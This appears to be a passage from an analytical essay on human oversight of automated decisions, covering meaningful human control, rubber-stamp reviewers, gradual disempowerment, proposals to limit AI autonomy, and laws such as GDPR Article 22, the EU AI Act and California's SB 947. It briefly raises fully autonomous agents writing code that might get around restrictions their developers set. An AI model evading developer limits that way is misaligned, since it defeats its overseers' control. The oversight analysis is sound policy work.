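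A person can approve every action without having real control, for example if she pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. So Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control supports giving someone the knowledge and power to change or stop the system, which costs far less than having staff decide every claim. Their account leaves open whose reasons the system should follow, and they accept that a system could be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

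An organisation may instead keep a person in the process only so that someone can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for events she had little control over.

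A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and failing to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had also asked her to keep watch for hours while little happened, which people do badly.

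A reviewer who catches 15% of errors may close the responsibility gap only formally. If she signs a wrongful refusal that the system prepared, the agency can name her as the official responsible, although she had little chance of stopping the mistake. It would be fairer to blame whoever decided how many cases she must sign in a day.

### The claim to be heard

People may want a human decision even when the system is right and someone is liable for its errors. One practical reason is that a person can respond to circumstances nobody had in mind when they wrote the rules. Suppose a claimant resigned because her manager kept turning up at her home, but the agency's form records only whether she resigned or was dismissed. An official can ask what happened and see why it matters.

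The other reason is respect, because an official who has to listen to the claimant and give her reasons treats her as someone who is owed an explanation. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They argue that it overlooks the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about human beings.

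The legal scholar Aziz Huq's article "A Right to a Human Decision" examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds each inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He would instead give people a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The example of the 20 extra claimants supports his view, since being refused by an official instead of a computer doesn't help them pay their rent. A human decision can also be harder to question than a machine's, because assessors like those at St George's don't write their prejudices down.

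The Regulatory Review adds that the public may come to prefer government decisions made by AI, which would weaken any argument based on how people feel about machines today. But a right to a human decision might still win enough support to become law, even if Huq's criticism of its justification is correct. According to Shany (2023), moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support have in practice helped to justify new human rights.

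*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for a different right, modelled on due process, that would let individuals contest AI decisions. The agency could then use its more accurate system for first decisions and have people hear the appeals. Suppose half of the people who are wrongly refused file an appeal, and the hearing corrects four-fifths of those cases.

| Wrongful refusals per 1,000 valid claims | Staff decide first | System decides first |
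|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 30 | 10 |
| Corrected by a person on appeal | 12 | 4 |
| Remaining | 18 | 6 |

Claimants who want a hearing get one, and fewer people lose money. But if only one in ten appeals, the system's remaining errors rise from 6 to 9.2, and the people who don't appeal may be those who most needed help. Appeals can also get stuck in a backlog, as they did in Michigan. To avoid these problems, an official at the agency in the example could call everyone the system proposes to refuse and hear their side before the refusal takes effect.

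An appeal cannot undo permanent harm, such as death. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. One reply is that if the weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, following this principle would lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of the principle can accept those deaths, or they can argue that governments would kill more often if they no longer needed the agreement of soldiers, who have the power to refuse orders.

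### Losing control one permission at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends that argument to the economy, culture and government. People steer these openly by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices and soldiers to carry out its orders, so it cannot ignore them all. The paper compares a future government that relies on AI to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

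Even if an AI benefits system pays the right claims and an AI tax system collects the right sums, each as its operators asked, the public can lose the influence it had when people did the work.

Each permission for an AI system to take decisions can pass its own test even if the permissions together do harm. Suppose 50 agencies are each considering whether to let an AI system replace officials who might expose a bad policy or refuse an unlawful order. Replacing them saves the agency $100,000 but weakens a shared safeguard, which costs each of the 50 agencies $3,000. An agency that counts only its own gains and losses expects to gain $97,000, so it replaces its officials. If all 50 do this, each saves $100,000 but loses $150,000. Measuring the system's accuracy more carefully would not reveal the problem, because almost all of the loss from each decision falls on other agencies.

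The damage may also come late. If officials in ten agencies are enough to expose an abuse, replacing those in the other 40 may appear harmless. By the time further replacements remove the safeguard, the agencies may be unable to go back. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would make human staff harder to bring back. They also doubt that one institution would correct another, since a company that profits from automation can use the money to lobby the government that might have restrained it.

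This argument rests on incentives, with some support from history. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how well a whole economy or government serves people, because there is nothing outside it to compare it with. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while governments still need millions of human workers, those workers keep much of their influence. Still, the argument shows that good results in individual decisions are not evidence that the economy or government as a whole serves people well.

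Someone would have to track how much decision-making has passed to AI systems in total. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and how complex legislation has become. A government could use these figures to cap automation across a sector. But the more burdensome a limit is, the more people gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

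### The case for permanent limits

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, a limit that would still apply when systems improve. The paper ranks agents on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the agent chooses which functions to use and when to stop, but developers still decide which functions exist. At the fifth, which the paper calls full autonomy, the agent writes and runs new code, so it might find a way around restrictions its developers set.

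Mitchell and colleagues consider 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control. Small errors can build on one another over many steps, and actions that are safe separately can do harm together. The researchers see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and they prefer agents that people keep some control over.

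One argument for keeping a human decision relies on a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for an independent check, but weaker evidence for having a person approve what one machine reports, because the people who found the error had information from other systems.

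Their analysis draws on research and product descriptions, and does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It also finds that some benefits, such as how much an agent can help, may grow with autonomy. Their scale ranks agents by what they are able to do rather than what they are allowed to do without approval. A programming agent that writes and runs code belongs at the top even if its user approves every command, although keeping the code within preset limits might take it outside their definition. An agent that pays thousands of people through one fixed tool, with nobody reviewing the payments, ranks lower.

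In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose limiting the most capable systems to a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions but pursues no goals in the world. They would train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on the effects of its answers. They would also restrict some questions to hypothetical situations. For example, if an AI predicts that a bank will fail, the prediction could cause a panic that makes the bank fail. Asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its prediction removes any advantage in causing the panic.

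Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to speed up science, help researchers build more capable AI safely, and check the actions that agents propose. The last use makes advising harder to distinguish from acting. Suppose people decide to block any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and the Scientist AI estimates the chance at 3%. That estimate decides the case, because the action is blocked without a person considering it.

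Permanent limits also do harm that grows as systems improve. At an agency that handles 100,000 valid claims a year, leaving decisions to staff who are less accurate than the system means 2,000 more wrongful refusals annually. Sometimes there is no human decision to keep. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose, since a place with enough experts would not need it. A person also could not approve each turn of a driverless car's steering wheel. In such cases, a limit has to apply to where the system operates and what it may attempt.

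Competition makes voluntary limits hard to keep. A company that pays $2 to review each of a million decisions spends $2 million more than a rival that reviews none. Kulveit and colleagues think strict human oversight could eventually make a company uncompetitive. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things on their own. Over the next year, developers published most of the payment tools that Stein counted. Restraint can fade this quickly when it depends on each company's choice, which is a reason to put limits into law, where they would bind competitors too.

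Keeping AI in an advisory role may not preserve human control either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use AI to help decide disputes over unemployment benefits. The system reads the evidence and the hearing transcript, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The aim is to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

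The referee probably can't read the transcript of a hearing in five minutes, so she would have to rely on the AI's account of it. She also has an incentive to agree, because only disagreement leads to an investigation. If the referees sign nearly every draft, including the wrong ones, the AI is deciding the cases even though a person signs each ruling. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in politics, where elected politicians could go on passing laws while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

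### What the law requires

The European Union's highest court has ruled on this kind of influence in a case about credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*) if the decision affects them significantly. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

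A German lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it would explain only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Without this ruling, the woman might have had nobody to ask, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court did not say how often a lender must follow scores to count as drawing strongly on them. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies a refund system could be making the refund decisions even if the shop's clerk presses the button.

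Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each decision, though it does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

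Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22 of the GDPR and lets organisations automate significant decisions in more cases. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

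California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers a narrower kind of decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker in writing. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system.

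The law does not define "primarily". It also lets the reviewer corroborate the result with the data the system used. If a broken badge reader records a warehouse worker as absent for three days, the system may recommend firing her, and a manager who looks at the same log will agree. He would find the mistake only if he asked her supervisor or looked at the work she had done on those days. The law allows him to use such evidence but does not require it.

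An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, and that Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions on its own.

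### When a required reviewer makes things worse

Many governments now treat human review as the main safeguard. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) traces this idea through American policy, from the White House's national AI framework to new state laws, and doubts that a reviewer keeps anyone accountable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued more broadly that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

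Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency may promise that a person will check the results, and so get approval for a faulty system it couldn't otherwise justify. If the person can't catch the errors, the public gets the faulty system and a false sense of security. The agency and its supplier can then blame the reviewer, as Elish describes.

All four laws leave room for this, though not equally.

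| Law | What it asks for | How a weak review might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by automation alone, with exceptions | A clerk looks briefly at each case, and the organisation says that she decided |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets trained people understand, override and stop the system | The staff have the training and a stop button, but too many cases to use them |
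| UK Act of 2025 | Notice, human intervention and a chance to contest automated decisions | The person who reconsiders a case sees only the system's summary |
| California SB 947 | Human corroboration when an employer primarily relies on the system | The manager checks the result against the same faulty data |

Regulators could reject some of these reviews. European data protection authorities have said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules by having a person sign off. But none of the laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires an organisation to measure that share. California's penalty is small, at $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $120, so an employer who considered only this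 penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of paying it was below 24%. Public prosecutors can seek more, including punitive damages.

Human review can still help, despite Green's argument. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong less often when people took part. A legal duty also gives people something to enforce. A worker in California who learns that her employer relied on a score can ask for a description of her data and point out that the badge reader was broken. Without the law, she might never find out about the score.

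He proposes to move the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Nevada could test its oversight by planting errors in some drafts, giving its referees the planned five minutes per draft, and publishing the share of errors they caught. If they caught only 15%, the state would have to give them more time or admit that the AI was deciding the cases and defend the system on that basis.
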